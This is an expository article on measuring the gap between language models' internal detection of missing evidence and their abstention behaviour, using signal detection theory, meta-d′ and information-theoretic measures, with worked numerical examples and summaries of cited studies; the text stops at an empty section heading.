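# Measuring whether a language model's internal detection of missing evidence reaches its answers

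## Missing evidence, abstention and signal detection

Language models are sometimes asked questions that they lack the information to answer, such as a word problem with a missing number or a question about documents when the search returned nothing relevant. The model should then abstain, which means giving any output that doesn't commit to an answer, such as "I don't know" or "the context does not say". Models often answer anyway, and researchers can often find signs, inside the model or in the reasoning it writes before answering, that it had detected the missing evidence. The internal–output gap is the difference between how well a model's internal state separates questions with sufficient evidence from those without it and how well its outputs do. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people detect faint stimuli, has tools that might quantify this gap.

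In a typical case from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), models are told that Kyle paid $19.50 for last year's best-selling book and are asked for its original price. The question was made by deleting one sentence from a problem in GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. The full problem, reprinted in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), adds that the price reflects a 25% discount, so the answer is $26. Without that sentence, the question has no answer. GPT-4o asked for the discount rate. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers), wrote early on that the price was impossible to determine, but continued for more than two dozen paragraphs and settled on $26, "assuming a 25% discount".

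That is the figure Fan and colleagues had deleted. GSM8K is public, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been trained on the problem, or 25% may be a natural guess for a discount. One example isn't enough to tell which, but it does show that a model can have a fact available even when the question omits it.

### Kinds of missing evidence

An insufficient-evidence item is a question whose answer the model cannot determine from the information it has. Researchers make such items in several ways, which are less interchangeable than they look.

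The crudest way to test whether a model detects missing evidence is to delete text from a document and ask what is missing, such as a line of a poem or a clause of a contract. Deletion alone doesn't make a question unanswerable, since a document that has lost its third paragraph may still answer a question about its second. Detecting that text is missing is therefore a different task from judging whether enough remains to answer a question. The two tasks coincide when the cut is large enough. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes one such case, the dataset GSM8K-Abstain, which removes everything in the problem except the final question.

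Fan and colleagues define a missing-premise problem by how many answers follow logically from its premises. Exactly one answer must follow before a premise is removed, and either none or more than one afterwards. *TreeCut* (2025) creates such problems from a tree of variables linked by arithmetic, where cutting one link on the path to the solution guarantees that no solution exists. On its hardest setting, GPT-4o solved 84% of the intact problems but recognized only 39% of the cut ones as unsolvable. Abstention also depends heavily on how the premise goes missing. In Fan and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84.3% of items where the question came from a different problem, but on only 16.5% of those where a single number was missing.

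Evidence can also be missing from retrieved passages. Many systems search a document collection and instruct the model to answer from the results. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that when the search had found no evidence, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave an "I don't know" response 79.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did so 23.7% of the time. The model may well be able to answer from its training, so such an item lacks sufficient evidence only under the rule that answers must come from the passages.

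Evidence can also be missing because the model never learned a fact. The question is complete and has an answer, but training did not supply it. This makes measurement difficult because an experimenter cannot tell from the text alone whether to label the question sufficient or insufficient, since the label depends on what each model has learned.

These measurements are useful only if the items aren't trick questions. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) asked 83 participants to judge whether mathematical and common-sense questions were answerable. Participants identified the unanswerable ones well above chance, though on the mathematical questions they were better at recognizing the answerable ones.

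Papers also differ in what they count as an abstention. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to missing-premise problems into five types: silently inventing the missing fact, stating an assumption and answering on it, abstaining, giving a formula with the unknown left in, and asking for the fact. DeepSeek-R1's answer of $26 is the second type, so it is not an abstention, however many doubts precede it. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) makes the same distinction by coding "noticed" separately from "declined". The formula is harder to classify. Tong and colleagues reward it more than a plain abstention, while Fan and colleagues used a grading prompt that counts it as an answer for two of their four datasets. Abstention rates from different papers can be compared only after checking what each paper counts as an abstention.

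### Three explanations of the wrong answer

Explaining an answer like $26 requires looking at three things a model produces on the way to it: hidden activations, logits and written reasoning. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for the token, the hidden activations, which hold what the model has computed so far. The model turns the last layer's activations into logits, one score for each token it could write next. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the logit margin, which is the difference between the logits of two competing responses such as answering and abstaining, determines the odds between them. Written reasoning is text that the model generates before its final answer and then reads back as input. This text is produced from the activations but may leave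 out some of the information in them.

One explanation of the wrong answer is that the model did not detect the missing evidence. Its activations for the incomplete problem would then look just like those for a complete one, and it would compute an answer as usual.

Alternatively, the model may have detected that evidence was missing, but this detection did not affect the output. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a second language model read the reasoning that two models wrote on problems with insufficient information. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognized the missing information in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognized it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes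 (simple classifiers) on the activations of five models. By the end of the reasoning, the probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy in most of the models, but four of the five abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable problems.

The remaining possibility is that the information reached the output but fell short of the threshold for abstaining. Abstaining then scores higher than it would on the intact problem, but still lower than answering. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that looks like this when they interrupted models mid-reasoning and asked for an answer. The models said "I don't know" less often, and with lower confidence, in runs that went on to fail than in runs that ended in a correct abstention. They conclude that the signal is present but too weak to act on. A weak signal at the output could equally mean that much of it was lost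 along the way, and the two explanations call for different fixes. Lowering the threshold fixes the problem if the output scores still separate questions with missing evidence from intact ones, but otherwise it makes the model abstain on the intact ones too.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates the ability to detect a signal from the willingness to report it. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for radar operators and for people listening for faint tones. Someone who rarely reports a tone may have poor hearing or may just be reluctant to say yes.

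In the signal detection terms used below, the signal is missing evidence and "yes" means abstaining. A hit is an abstention on an insufficient item, and a false alarm is an abstention on a sufficient one. Answering an insufficient item is a miss, and answering a sufficient item is a correct rejection, whether or not the answer is right. Some papers reverse this convention. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, "yes" means that the model should act, so a model that holds back has a positive criterion there and a negative one here.

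Suppose that each question produces a single quantity inside the model, the strength of the evidence that something is missing. Over sufficient items, this quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over insufficient items, it follows the same curve shifted to the right by a distance d′ (read "d-prime"). The curves overlap, so some sufficient items produce stronger evidence that something is missing than some insufficient ones. The model abstains whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold k. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of sufficient items above k, and the hit rate is the proportion of insufficient items above k.

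Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then z(false-alarm rate) = −k and z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

This is the sensitivity. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, k − d′/2, which works out as

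c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means reluctance to abstain. Take three invented models, each tested on 100 insufficient and 100 sufficient items:

| Model | Abstentions on insufficient items | Abstentions on sufficient items | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| C | 40 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.15 |

For model A, z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.10) = −1.282, which gives d′ = 1.806. A benchmark that reported only abstentions on insufficient items would rank A and B equal and C last. But B gets its 70 hits by abstaining often on both kinds of item, while C separates the two kinds as well as A does and has a higher threshold for abstaining. Lowering that threshold would make C match A, whereas B could not match A at any threshold.

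The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. A and C lie on the same curve, and B lies on a lower one. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen insufficient item produces more evidence of absence than a randomly chosen sufficient one. It is 0.5 at chance, about 0.90 for A and C, and 0.71 for B. A set of plain answers and abstentions gives only one point on the curve, so tracing the rest requires a graded quantity, such as the logit margin.

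Real models show the same patterns. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the right option present and one with a wrong option in its place, and both let the model abstain. With the right option missing, Claude Fable 5.1 abstained on 46.9% of trials and Claude Opus 5 on 47.5%. With it present, they abstained on 36.1% and 41.3%. Those rates give a d′ of 0.28 for Fable 5.1 and 0.16 for Opus 5, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the two may not differ. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained far less, on 10.3% of trials with the right option missing and 6.4% with it present, but its d′ of 0.26 is about the same as Fable 5.1's. Those two models differ mostly in their criterion, which is 1.39 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.22 for Fable 5.1.

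All these sensitivities are low, and poor detection of missing evidence is only one possible reason. A model that never learned the Arctic finding cannot tell whether the right option is on the list, so abstaining on both versions is reasonable, but the scoring counts half of those abstentions as false alarms.

DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 16.5% of the GSM8K questions with one number removed and 0.2% of the intact ones. Although it rarely abstained on the damaged questions, the two rates give a d′ of about 1.9, higher than model A's, and a criterion of 1.9, which means it abstained only when the evidence of a gap was very strong. This d′ is unreliable because the 0.2% is about one question in 582, and five such questions instead of one would cut it to about 1.4. The calculation also assumes two bell curves of equal width. DeepSeek-R1 would produce the same two rates if it had registered one gap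 in six very clearly and the others not at all, and a single point on the ROC curve cannot distinguish that from a high threshold.

Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included suspicion that the question was unsolvable in 95.5% of responses to the damaged questions. Without a false-alarm rate, this hit rate doesn't show whether the model can distinguish damaged questions from intact ones, since a model that voiced doubts about every question would score at least as high. The detection rates from Gu and colleagues have the same limitation because they cover only insufficient items. Liu and colleagues' probes are better evidence because they had to classify both intact and damaged problems.

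When a test includes both kinds of item, the three explanations predict different values of sensitivity and c. If the model never detected the absence, sensitivity is near zero in the activations and at every later stage. If the information was lost before it reached the logits, sensitivity is high in the activations and low in the logit margin. If the threshold is the cause, sensitivity is also high in the logit margin, and c is well above zero.

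### Decisions and confidence in them

Everything so far concerns what psychologists call a type-1 task, a decision about the world, which here is whether the evidence is present or missing. A type-2 task is a judgment about whether that decision was correct, usually given as a confidence rating. Someone whose confidence is high after right decisions and low after wrong ones has good type-2 sensitivity, even if the decisions themselves are mediocre. The type-2 ROC and meta-d′ measure this sensitivity. With language models the two levels are easy to confuse, because "I don't know" sounds like a report of low confidence. Under the convention above, it is a type-1 "yes", meaning that evidence is missing, and a model can give it with high or low confidence. "$26, but I'm not sure" is a type-1 "no", and the doubt may concern the arithmetic rather than the missing discount.

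## How the type-2 ROC and meta-d′ are computed

Measuring type-2 sensitivity requires knowing the type of item, the model's decision and its confidence in that decision for every trial. A fourth invented model, D, judges whether each of 2,000 questions contains enough information to answer it. D responds "missing" or "sufficient" and rates its confidence in that response as high, medium or low. Half the questions lack enough information, and the counts are symmetrical to keep the arithmetic short.

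| Item | Response | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | "missing" (hit) | 375 | 233 | 233 | 841 |
| Insufficient | "sufficient" (miss) | 35 | 47 | 77 | 159 |
| Sufficient | "missing" (false alarm) | 35 | 47 | 77 | 159 |
| Sufficient | "sufficient" (correct rejection) | 375 | 233 | 233 | 841 |

The last column alone gives the type-1 result. The hit rate is 0.841 and the false-alarm rate 0.159, so d′ is 2.0 and the criterion is 0.

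### Building the type-2 ROC

The type-2 analysis regroups the same trials by whether the decision was right. Hits and correct rejections are right, and misses and false alarms are wrong. Two rates then describe the confidence ratings:

type-2 hit rate = P(high confidence | right decision)

type-2 false-alarm rate = P(high confidence | wrong decision)

D gave high confidence ratings to 750 of its 1,682 right decisions and 70 of its 318 wrong ones, which gives rates of 0.45 and 0.22. The researcher chooses where "high" begins, and counting medium ratings as high too gives rates of 0.72 and 0.52. A three-level scale therefore yields two points on the ROC, and an H-level scale yields H − 1.

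The type-2 ROC plots these points, with the type-2 false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, and joins them to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under it, AUROC2, is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 when confidence separates right from wrong decisions perfectly. The AUROC2 for D is 0.64.

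### Why the area depends on the decisions

Whether 0.64 is good depends on how well confidence could have done, which signal detection theory lets us calculate. We measure the evidence from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so sufficient items center on −d′/2 and insufficient ones on +d′/2. An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its decision, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the threshold. In this example, the threshold is at the midpoint, and confidence is high whenever the evidence is more than one unit away from it.

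With d′ = 2, the curve for insufficient items centers on 1. Half of it lies beyond the upper confidence cut-off and 84.1% beyond the threshold, so the type-2 hit rate is 0.5/0.841, or 0.59. The curve for sufficient items centers on −1. Only 2.3% of it lies beyond the cut-off and 15.9% beyond the threshold, so the type-2 false-alarm rate is 0.14. The other response gives the same rates by symmetry. With d′ = 1 and the same cut-offs, the rates are 0.45 and 0.22. Sweeping the cut-offs over their whole range gives an AUROC2 of 0.80 when d′ = 2 and 0.66 when d′ = 1.

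Both observers use all the evidence they have. The weaker one has a lower area only because its two curves overlap more, so its mistakes often come from evidence nearly as far from the threshold as the evidence behind its correct decisions. A difference in AUROC2 between two models may therefore reflect only a difference in d′. Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that almost all studies of confidence in language models use measures with this flaw.

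The area under the type-2 ROC also changes with the type-1 criterion. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, derived the best type-2 ROC an observer could achieve at each criterion. The area was largest when the criterion was so extreme that the observer gave the same response on almost every trial. Nearly all correct responses are then to one kind of item and nearly all errors are to the other, so telling correct responses from errors becomes the same task as telling the items apart. For d′ = 1, the area rises from 0.66 to about 0.76, the area under the type-1 ROC. A language model that almost never abstains would have a larger area for the same reason, without any improvement in its confidence.

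An older shortcut was to put the type-2 rates straight into the formula for d′. The result, type-2 d′, is no better. Barrett and colleagues held an ideal observer's d′ at 1 and moved only the thresholds, keeping every rate between 0.05 and 0.95. Type-2 d′ was 0.40 at one setting and 0.95 at another, and more extreme settings produced values below zero and above d′. The formula requires two complete bell curves, but the evidence behind right and wrong decisions follows bell curves cut off at the threshold.

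Galvin and colleagues derived the correct distributions in 2003. In their approach, the observer converts the evidence into a single type-2 quantity and compares it with one confidence cut-off. If that quantity is the raw evidence, strong evidence that nothing is missing counts as low confidence, and the curve can fall below chance. Distance from the threshold works better, and the likelihood ratio works best. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the decision is right, divided by its probability if the decision is wrong. The researcher can then compare the observed curve with the best possible one.

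Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, use a simpler method. They leave the evidence as it is and put separate confidence cut-offs on each side of the threshold, so they need not assume that an observer applies matching standards to its two responses. In their example with d′ = 2, mismatching the standards by moving the cut-offs from −1 and 1 to −1.5 and 0.76 leaves the overall type-2 false-alarm rate at 0.14 but lowers the hit rate from 0.59 to 0.54. Under the approach of Galvin and colleagues, this is a loss of sensitivity. Maniscalco and Lau attribute it to where the observer sets its criteria and exclude it from their measure, though they concede that either interpretation is defensible.

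### Fitting meta-d′

An ideal observer with d′ = 1 would have D's type-2 rates of 0.45 and 0.22, so D's meta-d′ is about 1. D makes its decisions with a d′ of 2, but its confidence ratings are only as good as those of an ideal observer with half that sensitivity.

D's numbers were easy to match by eye, but most data require a fit. Maniscalco and Lau introduced the method in 2012 and described it in full in a 2014 chapter. The first step is to calculate d′ and c from the type-1 responses alone, along with the relative criterion c′ = c/d′. For any candidate value of meta-d′, the threshold is meta-d′ × c′. Model A from the previous section has a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38, so its c′ is 0.21. If the candidate is 0.9, the threshold is 0.19.

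Holding c′ constant as d′ changes keeps the threshold in a similar place relative to the two curves, whereas holding c or the likelihood ratio at the threshold constant can shift it substantially. Maniscalco and Lau consider an observer with d′ = 3, c = 1 and a hit rate of 69%, and then reduce d′ to 1. If c′ is constant, the threshold moves to 1/3 and the hit rate is 57%. If c is constant, the threshold stays at 1 and the hit rate falls to 31%. If the likelihood ratio is constant, the threshold moves to 3 and the hit rate falls below 1%.

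Next come the probabilities of each confidence rating. Write m for half of meta-d′, t for the threshold, and t₁ and t₂ for the cut-offs above it where medium and high confidence begin. Φ(x) is the proportion of the standard bell curve below x. When the item is insufficient and the response is "missing", the model predicts

P(high) = [1 − Φ(t₂ − m)] / [1 − Φ(t − m)]

P(medium) = [Φ(t₂ − m) − Φ(t₁ − m)] / [1 − Φ(t − m)]

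and the remainder is low. For false alarms, −m replaces m. For "sufficient" responses, the same logic applies to the areas below the threshold, with their own two cut-offs.

Dividing by the whole area on one side of the threshold makes each probability conditional on the response. The fit therefore depends on how confidence was distributed among the hits and among the false alarms, not on how many of each there were. Type-1 performance enters only through c′, which allows meta-d′ to differ from d′.

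The last step is to find the parameters under which the observed ratings are most probable. The quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood,

log L = Σ n(y, s, r) × log P(y | s, r)

where n(y, s, r) is the number of trials with confidence y, item type s and response r. With three confidence levels there are five free parameters, namely meta-d′ and four cut-offs, and eight independent proportions for them to match, so the fit is usually approximate. For D, it would give a meta-d′ close to 1 with cut-offs near 0.5 and 1 on either side of the threshold.

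Meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, so the two can be compared as a ratio (M-ratio, meta-d′/d′) or a difference (M-diff, meta-d′ − d′). For D, the M-ratio is about 0.5 and the M-diff is about −1. An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1 and an M-diff of 0.

Whether to use meta-d′ or the M-ratio depends on the purpose. Maniscalco and Lau describe two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, but one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2. Their confidence ratings are equally useful to anyone deciding which of their responses to trust. However, the observer with a d′ of 2 had better evidence, and its confidence ratings didn't fully reflect it. Someone looking for information that a system has but does not express needs the M-ratio.

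We can't tell from a low M-ratio how the information was lost. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials from an observer with d′ = 2, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. The fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.07 and closely reproduced the simulated ratings. Quite different mechanisms could produce ratings that fit equally well, so they call the measure descriptive rather than explanatory.

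### Separate fits, unequal curves and groups

A single meta-d′ averages over the two responses. An observer's confidence might separate correct from incorrect responses well when it answers "missing" and poorly when it answers "sufficient", and that difference would itself be of interest in a study of missing evidence. Response-specific meta-d′ applies the same procedure to only the ratings that follow one response. When Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with more confidence noise after one response than after the other, the overall fit gave 1.17, while the separate fits gave 0.77 and 1.56. But each separate fit has less data, and Barrett and colleagues found the separate values less stable than the combined one.

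Response-specific values are also easy to misread. Everything so far has assumed two bell curves of equal width. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose curves had unequal widths, with a ratio of standard deviations of 0.7. Its insight was perfect for both responses, because its confidence used all the evidence behind its decisions. The standard analysis, which assumes equal widths, gave a d′ of 1.7 and response-specific values of 1.05 and 2.40, which would wrongly suggest poor insight into one response and impossibly good insight into the other. A real difference in insight can also be mistaken for unequal widths. Data from an observer with equal curves but noisier confidence after one response gave an estimated ratio of 0.75.

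An unequal-variance version of meta-d′ exists, and the equations of Barrett and colleagues include a separate width for the second curve. One pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot determine that width. Researchers usually get the extra points on the type-1 ROC by treating different confidence levels as different thresholds, so any flaws in the confidence ratings carry over into those points. A cleaner method is to shift the threshold itself, by changing how common each kind of item is or how heavily each mistake is penalized, and to collect a new pair of rates each time. This takes many more trials, but it matters here because human judgments about absence are a standard case of curves with unequal widths.

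When there are many participants with few trials each, fitting them separately gives noisy estimates. Fleming's hierarchical Bayesian version, published in 2017, estimates the group and the individuals together, treating the logarithm of each participant's M-ratio as a draw from a normal distribution that describes the group. This pulls the estimates for participants with few trials toward the group average, and it gives a range of plausible values for the group instead of a single number. The method also works when some cells are empty, for example because a participant never made a high-confidence error. However, the individual estimates are no longer independent, so they are poorly suited to later comparisons between individuals.

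### What the fit assumes, and ratios above 1

All these versions share three assumptions. First, there are exactly two possible responses, one of which is correct on each trial, so free-form answers must be recoded. Second, the evidence follows normal distributions. Third, the decision and the confidence both depend on a single quantity, although the confidence may use a noisier or sharper copy of it.

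An M-ratio above 1 should mean that confidence draws on evidence the decision did not use. For example, people sometimes realize they have pressed the wrong key just after pressing it. Barrett and colleagues simulated an observer whose evidence kept building up after the decision, and meta-d′ was above d′ at every threshold they tried. When the evidence faded after the decision, meta-d′ was below d′. Both results varied little as the thresholds moved, although they varied more when the two curves had unequal widths.

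But a failed assumption can also push the ratio above 1. In the simulation with unequal curves, the ratio was 2.40 divided by 1.7, or 1.4. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) describes another case, an observer that either knows the answer for certain or guesses, and knows which it is doing. To have the accuracy that normally goes with d′ = 2, it would guess on 32% of trials and be certain on the other 68%. All its errors would be guesses, so it would never make an error with high confidence. Its meta-d′ would therefore be far above 2, even though it received no new information after the decision. A language model could easily resemble this observer, as DeepSeek-R1 would if it registered some gaps very clearly and the others not at all.

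Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, adds that mixing easy and hard items in one analysis inflates the M-ratio, and that a ratio below 1 may come from an unsteady confidence cut-off without any loss of evidence. Rahnev advises against automatically reading a ratio below 1 as information lost on the way to confidence, or one above 1 as information gained. Question sets for language models nearly always mix difficulties, so the warning about mixing applies to almost any M-ratio calculated from them.

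### How the measures perform on human data

Simulations show how a measure behaves when its assumptions hold. Rahnev tested 17 measures on actual confidence ratings, using six datasets from people doing two-choice visual tasks. In one test, he checked whether the measures respond to worse ratings by lowering confidence one step on some correct decisions and raising it one step on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. Altering 2% of trials reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% reduced it to 0.72.

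Rahnev's other tests checked whether a measure changes when it should not. For task performance, Rahnev compared easy and hard versions of the same task. For confidence bias, a general tendency toward high or low ratings, Rahnev recoded the same ratings upward or downward. The table gives both results as Cohen's d, the change in a measure divided by its standard deviation, so values near 0 are best. The response-bias column gives the correlation between the measure and the size of the criterion. The "split-half" reliability column compares odd with even trials, using 100 trials at a time, and the "test–retest" reliability column compares different days, using 400.

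| Measure | Easier task | Higher confidence | Response bias | Split-half | Test–retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| M-diff | −0.58 | 0.43 | −0.002 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.29 |

Meta-d′ and AUROC2 rise steeply when the task gets easier, as the theory predicts. Dividing by d′, as the M-ratio does, removes most of this effect but overcorrects slightly. Subtracting d′, as M-diff does, overcorrects more, so M-diff fails to control for difficulty, which is its purpose. Meta-noise is the amount by which confidence cut-offs jitter from trial to trial, as estimated by a model. It does about as well as the M-ratio, and because confidence bias moves the two in opposite directions, a result that appears on both is unlikely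 to come from that bias. Rahnev concludes that every measure has faults and that none is clearly better than the M-ratio.

The near-zero correlations with response bias come from ten participants using a two-level confidence scale, and they seem to contradict what Barrett and colleagues found for AUROC2. Rahnev limits the conclusion to the amount of bias usual in experiments, and the high criteria of Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 may well lie outside that range.

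A person's M-ratio is similar on odd and even trials but varies a good deal from day to day, with a test–retest reliability of only 0.42. Meta-d′ and AUROC2 have higher test–retest values, but this may be only because d′ itself is stable, at 0.84. An earlier analysis by Guggenmos found a lower split-half reliability for the M-ratio, about 0.7 even with 400 to 600 trials. Rahnev attributes the gap to the mixture of conditions in Guggenmos's data. If so, trials from a single well-controlled condition are more useful than a larger and more varied set.

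The M-ratio is also unreliable when decisions are poor, because it divides by d′, which is then small. If the true d′ is 0.2 and the estimate is off by 0.1, the ratio either doubles or falls by a third. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per participant, or 400 for comparing individuals, and a d′ above 1, which for an unbiased observer means an accuracy of about 69%. The three models compared on the Arctic questions all fell far short of that, so an M-ratio for any of them on that test would be close to meaningless.

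Extreme rates also make meta-d′ unstable, because the function z changes very fast near 0 and 1, so one trial more or less can move the estimate a long way. Barrett and colleagues suggest excluding any participant with a type-1 rate, type-2 rate or rate implied by the fit that is below 0.05 or above 0.95. They tested this by simulating 10,000 participants with 50 trials each. Meta-d′ varied more between participants than d′ did, and was biased. Under the strict exclusion rule the bias was downward, and larger than the upward bias under a looser rule. In another simulation with 300 trials each, the bias was roughly zero under both rules, and the strict rule reduced the variation considerably.

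### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan's alternative drops the bell curves and asks how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the decision was right. If a decision is right with probability p, the uncertainty is the entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The measure, meta-I, is the entropy before seeing the confidence rating minus the average entropy that remains afterwards:

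meta-I = h(P(right)) − Σ P(y) × h(P(right | y))

where the sum runs over the confidence levels y. In information theory this is the mutual information between confidence and accuracy.

Dayan works through the ratings of one participant who judged which way a striped patch was tilted. The participant was right on 855 of 998 trials, so the entropy of their accuracy was 0.593 bits. They were right on 415 of the 420 trials they rated high confidence, which leaves 0.093 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer was right. They were right on 440 of the 578 low-confidence trials, which leaves 0.793 bits. Averaging the two remaining uncertainties, weighted by how often each rating occurred, and subtracting the result from 0.593 gives a meta-I of 0.094 bits. The same calculation for model D gives a meta-I of 0.026 bits, from an initial entropy of 0.632 bits.

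Like AUROC2, meta-I depends on type-1 performance, but not monotonically. It is small when d′ is low, because the observer has little basis for telling its errors from its correct responses. It is also small when d′ is very high, because the observer makes few errors to identify. Dayan therefore proposes two ways of normalizing it.

Meta-I1r, the counterpart of the M-ratio, divides meta-I by the value for an ideal observer with the same d′ who reports confidence on a continuous scale. An ideal observer reaches 0.052 bits at d′ = 1 and about 0.117 bits at d′ = 2, so D's meta-I1r is 0.22, well below its M-ratio of 0.5. Part of the difference arises because D has only three confidence levels, but an ideal observer with d′ = 2 and D's fitted cut-offs would still convey 0.10 bits, about four times as much as D. An M-ratio of 0.5 therefore means half the sensitivity, in standard deviations, but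 can mean only a quarter of the information. The two measures still mostly rank participants similarly, and they were closely related across the 60 combinations of participant and difficulty that Dayan examined.

Meta-I2r divides by the entropy of accuracy, h(P(right)), which gives the fraction of uncertainty about whether the decision was right that confidence removes. For D this is 4%. Meta-I2r is the better choice when confidence has its own source of information. In one of Dayan's simulations, an observer with d′ = 1 rated its confidence using a noisy copy of the evidence and a separate, very good clue. The M-ratio was 4.5 and meta-I1r was 12, but neither measure has a natural upper limit to judge these values against. Meta-I2r was 0.7, so confidence removed 70% of the uncertainty.

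Only meta-I and meta-I2r avoid assuming Gaussian distributions. Meta-I1r still depends on that assumption because its denominator is calculated for a Gaussian observer. The observer who either knows or guesses conveys 0.31 bits at the accuracy corresponding to d′ = 2, so its meta-I1r is about 2.7, even though its confidence uses no information beyond what its decisions used.

Meta-I also grows with the number of confidence levels, provided that the observer uses them well. Dayan regards this as a merit, because someone who can distinguish an 82% chance of being right from an 88% chance knows more than someone who cannot. However, two models' scores are comparable only if both models use the same scale. In small samples, chance patterns between confidence and accuracy look like information. Dayan corrects for this by shuffling the ratings among the trials to see how much apparent information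 arises by chance.

In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Meyen, Göppert and Schrenk use another normalization, called relative meta-information. They calculate the least and the most information that confidence could convey at a given accuracy. In a 2026 conference talk, *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, Meyen, Göppert and Franz describe the resulting scale, which runs from 0 at the lower bound to 1 at the upper bound and needs no assumption about the evidence. At the same symposium, Manuel Rausch reported unsatisfactory results for the meta-d′ model, which he had tested with nine others on 13 experimental datasets.

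It is not yet known whether the information measures do better in practice, because they were not among the 17 measures Rahnev tested. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen have announced a comparison that puts them through the same tests. Until there are results, reporting meta-I alongside the M-ratio is a precaution that takes little extra work, since both come from the same table of counts. A disagreement between them would suggest that the bell curves describe the data poorly.

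## Confidence about absence in human perception

People tend to be less confident when they report that nothing was there than when they report that something was, and their confidence predicts less well whether they are right. Psychologists have measured this difference mostly with the response-specific type-2 ROC, and they disagree about its cause. One view is that people have to infer absence, which makes it harder to judge. The other is that the evidence varies more from trial to trial when something is present, which would produce the same difference even in someone with perfect self-monitoring.

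In these experiments the signal is usually a visual stimulus, so a hit means reporting a stimulus that was there and a false alarm means reporting one that was not. Answering "no" means reporting that the stimulus was absent. This reverses the convention used above for language models, where "yes" meant that evidence was missing.

### Inferring absence from not noticing

*Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) describes a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing, wonders whether their nose is working, and sniffs a mandarin. It smells normal, so the shopper becomes more confident that there are no durians. They have learned that they would have smelled a durian if there had been one, but nothing new about the shop's stock.

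A short calculation shows how much this knowledge matters. Suppose that a stimulus appears on half of all trials, that the observer never imagines one, and that the observer notices a real one with probability q. When the observer notices nothing, the probability that nothing was there is

P(absent | nothing noticed) = 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)] = 1 / (2 − q)

This is 0.91 if q is 0.9 and 0.67 if q is 0.5. The observer has the same experience in both cases, so the right confidence depends entirely on q, which is a fact about the observer. An observer who notices the stimulus can be certain it is present, whatever q is.

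Mazor argues that people get this knowledge from a mental self-model, a simplified and largely unconscious representation of their own perception and attention. The model predicts what they would experience if the world were different, including what they would have seen had the stimulus been there. If that is right, an inaccurate or outdated self-model can distort people's confidence that a stimulus was absent, but mostly not their confidence that one was present.

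### Detection and discrimination at equal accuracy

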